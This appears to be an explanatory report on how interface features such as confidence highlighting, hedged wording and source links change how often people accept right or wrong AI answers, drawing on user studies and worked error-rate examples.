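# How interface design changes the measured risk of the same underlying model

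## Model, product and user: the terms and how reliance is measured

Interface design for AI covers the choices that determine how people see a model's output and what they have to do before they act on it. A model is the trained system that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. Almost everyone uses a model through a product, which combines the model with instructions, filters, tools, settings and a screen. People can make more mistakes with one product than with another that uses the same model, so a risk that researchers measure in one may not hold for the other.

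Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common painkiller. One screen shows the answer alone in large type, above a button that copies it into a patient's notes. Another shows the same answer next to a link to the official dosing table, and the button doesn't work until the reader has opened the link. Some readers of the second screen will check the table, notice that the doses differ and stop. Others will open the link, close it and press the button anyway, and a few will find the extra step so tiresome that they ignore the chatbot next time, when it is right. The number of people who end up with the wrong dose is the number who see the wrong answer times the share who act on it, and the interface can change that share without any change to the model.

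*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two interfaces to the same AI tool, a set of image-recognition networks. Nineteen radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars used the tool to read the same 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw its findings together with the X-ray, while the other eight had to record their own diagnosis first and then click a button to reveal the findings. When the tool flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. With 19 people, this gap is only suggestive (the one-sided p-value is 0.07). It also doesn't show that the first group made more mistakes, since many of the tool's flags were right.

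### Two meanings of "interface"

Researchers use the word "interface" for both the display layer and the product layer. The display layer is the part of a product that changes how an output appears but not what it says. It includes type size, colour, position, a link beside the answer, a notice below it, and a pause before it appears. The product layer is the part that can change the output itself. It includes the system prompt (hidden instructions that a product gives the model before the user's message), filters that block or replace answers, routing that sends some questions to a different model, retrieval that fetches documents for the model to use, and memory of earlier conversations.

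A single experiment can change both the display layer and the product layer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of reducing bad reliance on GPT-4o. One coloured the words that the model had generated with low probability, and another instructed the model never to state its answer outright. The colouring belongs to the display layer because it leaves the wording of the advice unchanged, while the instruction belongs to the product layer because it changes the text people read.

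When an experimenter changes only the display, the text stays constant, so any difference in behaviour comes from the screen. A product change also alters the text and may alter the accuracy of the answers, so a difference in user error can combine the effect of that accuracy with a change in how people use the answers. Most evaluations query a model through an API, the programming connection that software uses, which bypasses the screen and often much of the product layer. The same model can score differently through an API than in a chat product.

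In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) sort the causes of bad reliance slightly differently, into model characteristics (humanlike phrasing, confident wording, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user), system design (explanations, added friction) and user factors (expertise, limited time, mental habits). The first two categories overlap, since one sentence in a system prompt can make the same model hedge more or flatter less. User factors are easy to forget in an engineering setting, but a pharmacist and a hurried parent can respond differently to the same dosing screen.

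### Reliance as behaviour

Reliance means acting on a model's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can rely on advice from a source they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' stated reliance on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they actually followed its advice, so it explained about 18% of the variation.

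In the sense that fits most of the experiments, overreliance means accepting a wrong output, underreliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance more broadly, to include handing a task to an AI when one should not have. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, compares several vocabularies. A person who starts out wrong and switches to right advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one of them and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

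Some researchers also define the terms over a whole series of decisions, so that people over-rely if they follow a model more often than it is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why that total is not enough. If a model gets 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions right and a person follows it on 7, reliance looks perfect by the total. If the person followed the 7 right answers and overrode the 3 wrong ones, all 10 decisions come out right. If the person followed all 3 wrong answers and overrode 3 right ones, only 4 do. How much people rely on a model is therefore separate from how well they choose when to rely on it, and an interface can change either.

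### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the numbers in this field come from one experimental design, which psychologists developed to study how people take advice from other people. A "judge" has to make a decision, and an "advisor" offers an opinion. In the AI version, the model is the advisor.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical current trial. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with a short explanation, and the participant has to identify the features the AI highlighted, to show that they read it. Finally, the participant makes a second prediction and confidence rating. Comparing the two predictions shows whether the advice influenced them.

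In a two-stage trial, the participant answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. In a one-stage trial, the participant sees the question and the advice together and answers once. One-stage trials look more like everyday use, but *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that when the answer matches the AI's, the person may have taken the advice or may have thought the same all along. Asking for a first answer resolves this ambiguity. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that the first answer also lets researchers work out how well someone would do by combining their own judgement with the AI's in the best possible way, and then measure how far short real people fall.

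Asking for a first answer changes the behaviour under study, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who answered first later changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they and the tool disagreed. They may have anchored on their own view, and reopening a finished case takes effort. Measured overreliance will be lower with a design that makes people stick to their first answer than with one that shows the same AI's answer at once. People will also make less use of good advice. In the experiment, the radiologists who answered first agreed less with the tool both when it was right and when it was wrong.

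Bo and colleagues describe the opposite bias. They argue that paid online workers like their participants, who had no stake in the questions, may simply accept advice they see straight away, which makes overreliance look artificially high. They chose two stages to imitate a student who tries a problem before checking with a chatbot. Schoeffer and colleagues chose one stage because many real decisions involve no independent first attempt. Both choices are defensible because they imitate different users.

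The size of the effect is unsettled. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes earlier work in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. It also cites one comparison that found no significant difference in accuracy, and work in which experts who answered first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Tejeda and colleagues tested both forms on a task of sorting noisy photographs into 16 categories. They used a statistical model to infer what people in the one-stage form would have answered alone, and the inferred pattern of reliance was qualitatively similar to the one they observed directly in the two-stage form. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results could still differ by a few points, like the gap among the radiologists. Overreliance rates from one-stage and two-stage experiments should not go into the same ranking of interfaces.

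### Counting who changes their mind

Recording the person's first answer makes it possible to distinguish four outcomes in which the person and the AI initially disagree and the person then settles on one of their two answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines them roughly as follows.

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
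| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two fractions. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's own mistakes that they corrected when the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right) ÷ (all cases with first answer wrong and AI right)

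Relative self-reliance is the share of a person's own right answers that they kept when the advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right) ÷ (all cases with first answer right and AI wrong)

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. In the paper's experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a kind of classifier much older than today's language models. The 100 people who got plain advice scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance. They were hard to mislead but also hard to help, which a single figure for "agreement with the AI" would have hidden.

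Another reason to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately is that a combined score can rise without evidence that people have got better at telling the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice.

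Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, because such cases don't show whether the person relied on it. That is the right choice for isolating the AI's influence, but an estimate of risk also needs the cases in which the user and the model make the same mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of users would make the same mistake alone on the yes-or-no questions a model gets wrong. The other 60% start out right, and their relative self-reliance is 0.7, so 30% of them switch to the wrong answer. If those who already agreed with the model keep their answers, the share who finish with the wrong answer is 40% + (60% × 30%) = 58%. Someone counting bad outcomes in a live product would find that 58%, although the advice caused only 18 percentage points of it.

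*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts the two fractions as one of three main approaches and describes research on the validity of all three as limited. The fractions also fit chatbots badly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the judge-advisor design needs a clear separation between the person's contribution and the AI's, whereas a conversation with a chatbot goes back and forth. They also note that a chatbot's answers can be partly right and that requests such as relationship advice have no answer key.

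Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tried to get closer to real use. They gave 77 people a chatbot running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, planted plausible errors in its replies, and measured how far those errors influenced the quizzes, summaries and travel plans that people handed in. They also logged clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting, because in their view a final score cannot separate someone who considered a wrong answer and accepted it from someone who pasted it in unread. The difference matters because only the first person is likely to catch later errors.

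### From reliance to error rates

For a question with two possible answers, the step from reliance to risk is short. A user can go wrong in two ways: by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. If the model is right with probability *a*, then

user's error rate = (1 − *a*) × P(accept if wrong) + *a* × P(reject if right)

Here "accept" means that the person's final answer matches the model's, whatever they thought beforehand. With more than two options, the formula gives too low a figure because someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

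In an invented example, users of interface A accept 70% of a model's wrong answers and 95% of its right ones. Interface B presents the same model with a warning, and users accept 40% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones. The warning cuts overreliance by almost half, but whether it makes people safer depends on the model.

| Model accuracy | User error with A | User error with B (warning) | Error from accepting everything |
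|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 31% | 25% | 40% |
| 75% | 21.25% | 21.25% | 25% |
| 90% | 11.5% | 17.5% | 10% |

At 60% accuracy the warning helps. At 75% it makes no difference to the total, and at 90% it does harm, because wrong answers are rare and the warning mostly discourages users from accepting right ones. With the 90% model, users of either interface do worse than someone who accepts every answer without reading it (last column). Schoeffer and colleagues derive a general limit for two-option questions. People who follow a model with accuracy *a* less than 2*a* − 1 of the time must be less accurate than the model alone, whichever answers they override. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 80%.

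Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but some are often worse than others. Out of 1,000 questions to the 90% model, interface A leaves 70 accepted errors and 45 rejected right answers, while B leaves 40 and 135. B's warning therefore prevents 30 accepted errors but adds 90 rejections of right answers, so B is still the better interface if an accepted error is more than three times as bad as a rejected right answer. That is likely for a drug dose but unlikely for a film recommendation. At 99% accuracy, the same warning prevents 3 accepted errors and adds 99 rejections, so an accepted error would have to be more than 33 times as bad. A feature's effect on risk therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how bad each kind of error is, neither of which can be determined by looking at the interface.

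Experiments also show that reliance depends on the AI's role. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI in three roles. The Recommender, which stated its advice directly, lowered underreliance but raised overreliance. The Devil's Advocate did the reverse, whether or not the AI was accurate. The Analyzer, which supported the decision less directly, reduced both, but only when the AI performed poorly.

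The worked example holds the acceptance rates constant while accuracy changes, but real users probably adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a more capable model's mistakes are harder to spot because its output is more convincing. If so, acceptance of wrong answers would rise above 70% as the model improved, and a warning that still worked would have more over-reliance to prevent. The formula cannot show whether this happens, so both acceptance rates need to be measured again with the newer model.

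Published results can also be misread because many experimenters deliberately make half of the advice wrong. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a person answering 16 questions would see only one or two errors, too few to estimate how that person handles errors. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review classifier was right 86% of the time, but they chose the 16 reviews that each participant saw so that the advice was wrong on 8 of them. Bo and colleagues showed good and bad advice equally often, and they warn against reading their accuracy figures as a measure of GPT-4o.

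But the error rates from such an experiment belong to the experiment. In the top row of the table the warning looks like a clear success, ten points better than no warning; with the 90% model it is six points worse. The figures to carry away are the two acceptance rates, which anyone can then combine with the accuracy of the model they have in mind. Even those need some care, since people who keep running into bad advice may grow warier than they would be at home. (Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task, which should limit that.)

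### Calibration and discrimination

The invented warning appears on every answer, so it makes people warier of right answers as well as wrong ones. To do better, an interface has to give people some information about which answers are likely to be wrong. The usual choice is a confidence signal, which can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. If a model attaches "70%" to a large batch of answers and 70% of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and attaches 70% to every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so a user learns nothing about which 30 to check. A second model might attach 99% to each of its 70 right answers and 95% to each of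 its 30 wrong ones. Its average confidence is about 98%, so it is badly calibrated, but its discrimination is perfect. A user who knew to distrust anything below 97% would catch every error, while one who took the numbers at face value would accept nearly all of them.

The veterinary tool showed a milder form of the same split. It flagged a finding whenever its confidence that the finding was present reached 60%, yet only 52% of the flagged findings were present according to the majority of the experts who labelled the images. The researchers had picked difficult images and told the radiologists that the confidence figures might not match actual frequencies. The flag still separated cases rather well, appearing on 82% of the findings that were present and 6% of those that were absent.

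Researchers also use these terms loosely. Bo and colleagues call people's own confidence well calibrated if it is lower after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI, which is closer to discrimination as this report uses the term. The distinction matters in practice because a product team can fix poor calibration afterwards by relabelling the numbers, for example by changing "98%" to "70%". Relabelling doesn't improve discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

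## Confidence scores, highlighting and hedged wording

Before a product can show how sure a model is, its developers need a score for each answer. The most direct source is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of each letter works as a score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to one.

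Ordinary prose is harder to score. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each word. A word built from tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets their geometric mean, about 0.71, and the screen shows an uncertainty of 29%. This number measures how strongly the model favored the word, not whether the sentence is true. A model might split its probability between "doctors" and "physicians" in a true sentence, then write the wrong drug name with a probability of 0.98. For short answers, Steyvers and colleagues came closer to measuring truth by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and using the probability of "true" as the score.

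Developers can also prompt the model to output a confidence percentage with its answer. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was less accurate than probabilities read from the model.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If eight answers out of ten give the same year, the score is 80%. This takes several times as much computation per answer, and a mistake that the model repeats every time scores 100%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model's wording should at least match this kind of consistency, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer again. The wording would then accurately reflect the model's consistency, though the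 answer could still be wrong.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. In the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUCs for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

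An interface can show the same confidence score as a percentage, a bar, a colour behind low-confidence words or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Only the phrase changes the text of the answer, and an experimenter can keep the rest of the wording the same.

### Highlighting

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured the problem that highlighting is meant to solve. They asked 90 people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery service in each of five tasks. The right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine. The others used a tool that was built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and answered in plain text without sources.

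On the first four tasks the two groups were about equally accurate (92% with search and 95% with GPT-3.5), and the GPT-3.5 users took about half as long. The researchers chose the fifth task because the model tended to get it wrong by mixing up the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats folded down. On that task, 93% of the search users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the GPT-3.5 users.

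The 47% reflects how often the tool was right. Of the 51 people who used it, the 24 who got accurate information all chose correctly, and the 27 who got wrong information all chose wrongly. Among people who asked only once, most of those who got the wrong answer pasted in the task's own question, while those who got the right one tended to rephrase it. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried to refine the question. The GPT-3.5 users rated their tool about as reliable as the search users rated theirs.

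In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on GPT-3, a 2020 model that gave the researchers access to token probabilities. The same question always produced the same text, and only the colouring of the measurements varied. One group saw no colours, a second saw red behind any measurement with a token probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green behind the rest. On the hard task, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green.

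The improvement came mostly from people asking follow-up questions. In the group without highlighting, 19 people began the last two tasks by asking for a full comparison of the two vehicles, and only two of them followed up meaningfully on either task. In the groups with highlighting, 24 people began the easy second task this way, with 5 meaningful follow-ups, and 31 began the hard third task this way, with 15 meaningful follow-ups.

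The experiment's design favored highlighting. The researchers had put the true measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one of the hard task, so the red marks fell mostly on errors and a second query returned the right figures. A model without those instructions may repeat the same wrong figure when asked again. Even with this help, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

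Villavicencio and colleagues tested colouring without this kind of help. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw a red tint behind each word, darker where the token probability was lower, and could set a threshold to hide the fainter marks.

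Participants who saw tinted text agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw plain text. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy was 64.8% with the tint and 65.7% without it.

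Spatharioti and colleagues had coloured only the numbers that determined the answer. Colouring every word also marks places where the model merely had several ways to phrase something. A wrong answer with little red in it may also look verified. Some participants said the colouring showed them where to look, while others found it distracting.

### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") with impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. The researchers took the AI answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose them so that half were wrong. In the two groups with hedges, a random half of the answers had a hedge, whether or not they were right.

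| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges, while the changes with impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this doesn't establish that first-person wording is better. But people were less willing to use the system again after seeing first-person hedges (2.91 on a five-point scale) than impersonal ones (3.36). Participants' comments suggest this may be because more of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations (about 21%, against 7% with impersonal hedges).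 Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed the question or conflicting sources.

Even randomly placed hedges could raise people's accuracy because, as with the invented warning in the previous section, general suspicion helps when the AI is wrong half the time. In an exploratory analysis, impersonal hedges raised people's accuracy on the AI's wrong answers from 32.8% to 48.0% and lowered it on right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. As a rough estimate, if people's accuracy on right and wrong answers stayed the same with a model that is right 90% of the time, both kinds of hedge would lower overall accuracy instead of raising it, by about nine percentage points for impersonal hedges and two for first-person hedges.

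The first-person hedges may also have affected how people judged answers without one. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the group shown first-person hedges got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Perhaps seeing some hedged answers made them warier of the whole system.

Steyvers and colleagues studied what people infer from a model's ordinary wording. Their 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (a Google model from 2023) or gpt-4o-mini, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' confidence scores separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, so readers did not get most of the information in the scores.

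Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, and people used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better.

The researchers then varied the wording and length at random. Participants' confidence rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for only a hedge and an answer). Long explanations can therefore undo some of the effect of a hedge.

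The researchers estimated the effect of matching hedges to the model's confidence by keeping only the cases in which the random wording happened to fit the score. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system whose hedges matched throughout. With practice, people might learn to rely on such hedges or stop noticing them.

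The better estimates didn't help participants choose better answers of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was no higher when the wording matched the score. They could tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but most knew too little about the subjects to choose better ones. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

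### Scores for whole answers and reasoning steps

Villavicencio and colleagues also tested two displays based on the model's stated confidence. One was a red bar showing an uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. The other was a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each.

The single percentage was quite informative for these seven answers. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. The AUC is 0.92, though seven answers are too few to show how well the score works in general. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty above 50%, taken literally, means that the opposite answer is more likely. Reversing every such answer would have raised the number of correct answers from three to five out of seven.

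Participants who saw the bar got 61.7% of the eight questions right, compared with 65.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the bar seem to have used the percentage as a prompt to check the answer, but the answers were hard to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got half the questions wrong. Others said they didn't understand how the system arrived at its percentages.

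People checked less often with the diagram. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display of uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Their accuracy and their agreement with the AI hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people studied the diagram instead of looking at outside sources. Losing those checks did little harm on these questions, since checking wasn't working well anyway. The same display could do more harm where a quick search would answer the question.

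### The limit set by discrimination

Highlighting the SUV measurements worked well because the red marks fell mostly on errors. Real scores are often overconfident, so a display that marks answers red below 50% confidence can miss most errors. Moving the threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. When many right answers have the same score as the wrong ones, any threshold that catches the errors also flags those right answers.

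In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The product flags 170 answers as doubtful, using a good, poor or random signal. Users accept every unflagged answer, and they find the right answer whenever they check a flagged one. The good and poor signals have the highest and lowest AUCs that Yona and colleagues found.

| Signal | Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | Right answers flagged (of 900) | Errors left if users check every flag | Errors left if users check half |
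|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (AUC 0.85) | 80 | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Poor (AUC 0.70) | 53 | 117 | 47 | about 74 |
| Random (AUC 0.50) | 17 | 153 | 83 | about 92 |

All three versions of the product flag the same number of answers, so they look equally cautious. Clearer colours or better phrasing might persuade users to check every flag instead of half of them. With the poor signal, though, 47 errors would remain even if users checked every flag and made no mistakes, because the product flagged only the other 53. Flagging more answers would catch more errors, but users would also have to check more right answers and might start to ignore the flags.

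A product could withhold doubtful answers instead of flagging them, but the same limit applies. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the model's correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85 the share was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more, which is higher than any method they found achieves on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Flagging has a milder effect because users can still read the correct answers that get flagged.

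A display needs good discrimination to help people catch particular errors, but people must also be able to check the answers. The table is based on the assumption that checking works. It worked for the people choosing SUVs, who could ask again and get the true figures, but mostly failed for Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who had little knowledge of their own to rely on, and for the people who searched the web about difficult medical questions.

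### Models that guess

The newest model in these four experiments was gpt-4o-mini, from 2024. Current models know far more, but some still guess often when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 results for a test of factual knowledge on which models can decline to answer. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so for 55%. This percentage is called the "hallucination rate". GPT-6.2 Astra also answered the second-highest number of questions correctly among all the models tested.

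Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer 100 out of 1,000 questions correctly. At a hallucination rate of 59%, it would decline 41 of them and give wrong answers to the other 59. A product that displays confidence would have to mark those 59 without marking too many of the 900 right answers. It could use the model's scores to do this only if they were lower when the model guessed, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure. The product could then warn the user even though the model had answered instead of declining. If the scores were as high for guesses as for facts, the warning would have to come from outside the model, for example from a search. Developers therefore need to measure the AUC of the score they plan to show, on the kinds of question their users ask, and measure it again whenever they change the model.

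Highlighting can only mark words that are on the screen, so even a very good confidence score for each word would miss facts that the model leaves out. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of software questions because it was more likely to omit key facts.

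## Citations and source links

A source link lets readers check an answer against something other than the model and reject it if, for example, the page gives a different figure. But a link can also make an answer seem credible, so some readers accept it without opening the source. Checking helps only the readers who do it, while the appearance of credibility can affect anyone who sees the link, even when the answer is wrong.

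### Links to good sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with one AI answer that the researchers had prepared. The answers varied in whether they were right, whether they included a paragraph of explanation, and whether they included three links, and every participant saw all eight combinations. The explanations came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

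| What the screen showed | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links without an explanation raised the odds of agreement by about 35% when the answer was right and lowered them by about 40% when it was wrong. The difference between these effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The rise for right answers is less certain, since the researchers report no significant effect of links in that case.

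When answers came without links or an explanation, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly. The wrong answer to such a question tends to look more plausible than the right one. Half of the AI's answers in the study were wrong. If the agreement rates stayed the same with a model that is right 90% of the time, the error formula from the first section gives a user error rate of 37% with the answer only, 31% with links, 28% with an explanation and 26% with both. Links without an explanation would give the lowest error rate only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time.

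The links in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them led to real, relevant pages, and that these pages tended to be accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong. Someone who opened a link under a wrong answer therefore had a fair chance of finding the correct answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when the links contradicted it.

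Participants also judged answers by whether they had links. Another 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no links. Missing links stood out because participants saw some answers with links and some without, which wouldn't happen in a product that puts links under every answer. When a wrong answer had links but no explanation, participants' confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although 68% of those final answers were wrong.

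### How many people open them

Participants opened at least one link in only 26% of the cases that offered links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Part of that gap may come from more careful people clicking more, since participants chose whether to click. People who opened a link still answered wrongly more often than not, even though the pages were mostly accurate.

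Experiments probably overstate how often people check sources. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people explained their reasoning aloud while a researcher observed, and the click rate was 64%. Ordinary users have nobody watching them and usually have other things to do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 US adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, the data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked a link inside it about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

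The drop from 15% to 8% partly reflects the kind of search. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries and got AI summaries for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. People who search for a particular website nearly always click through to it, so searches without a summary would get more clicks even if summaries had no effect. This doesn't affect the 1% figure, but many of the people who didn't click may have had no reason to doubt the summary, or no great need for it to be right.

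A rough calculation shows how much the click rate matters. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened links for a quarter of the wrong answers. If opening a link fully explains the difference between 24% and 37% in that experiment, links would prevent about 3 errors per 100 wrong answers. At a click rate of 1%, they would prevent about 1 error per 1,000 wrong answers. People may well click more often when a mistake would be serious, but for everyday searches the effect of links must come mostly from people seeing them rather than opening them.

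### Trust without checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. The citations referred either to pages that a Google search had found for that answer or, for other participants, to random pages from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

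Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Random citations raised it by 0.126 points, 0.268 less than relevant ones, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. The regression therefore gives only weak support for the researchers' conclusion that even random citations raised trust.

The loss of 0.268 is hard to interpret. Relevant and random citations looked identical until a participant hovered over the numeral to see the web address, and participants did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. They checked too rarely for irrelevant pages to explain most of the loss. The loss may come from chance differences between the groups, especially because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

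Li and Aral provide better evidence, because they varied the quality of the links for each participant. Their 4,927 participants matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, and rated nine answers that Google's AI search gave in January 2024. Everyone saw the same text for each answer. References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.121. These effects are small, and only a large experiment could detect them.

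In the group with references, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust changed by −0.021, which is not statistically significant. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but a bad link there made no measurable difference either. The other links in those answers still worked, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links were all bad.

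Both experiments measured stated trust, not decisions. A difference of a tenth of a point on a trust scale may not change what anyone does, and neither experiment shows how many people accepted a wrong answer because of its citations.

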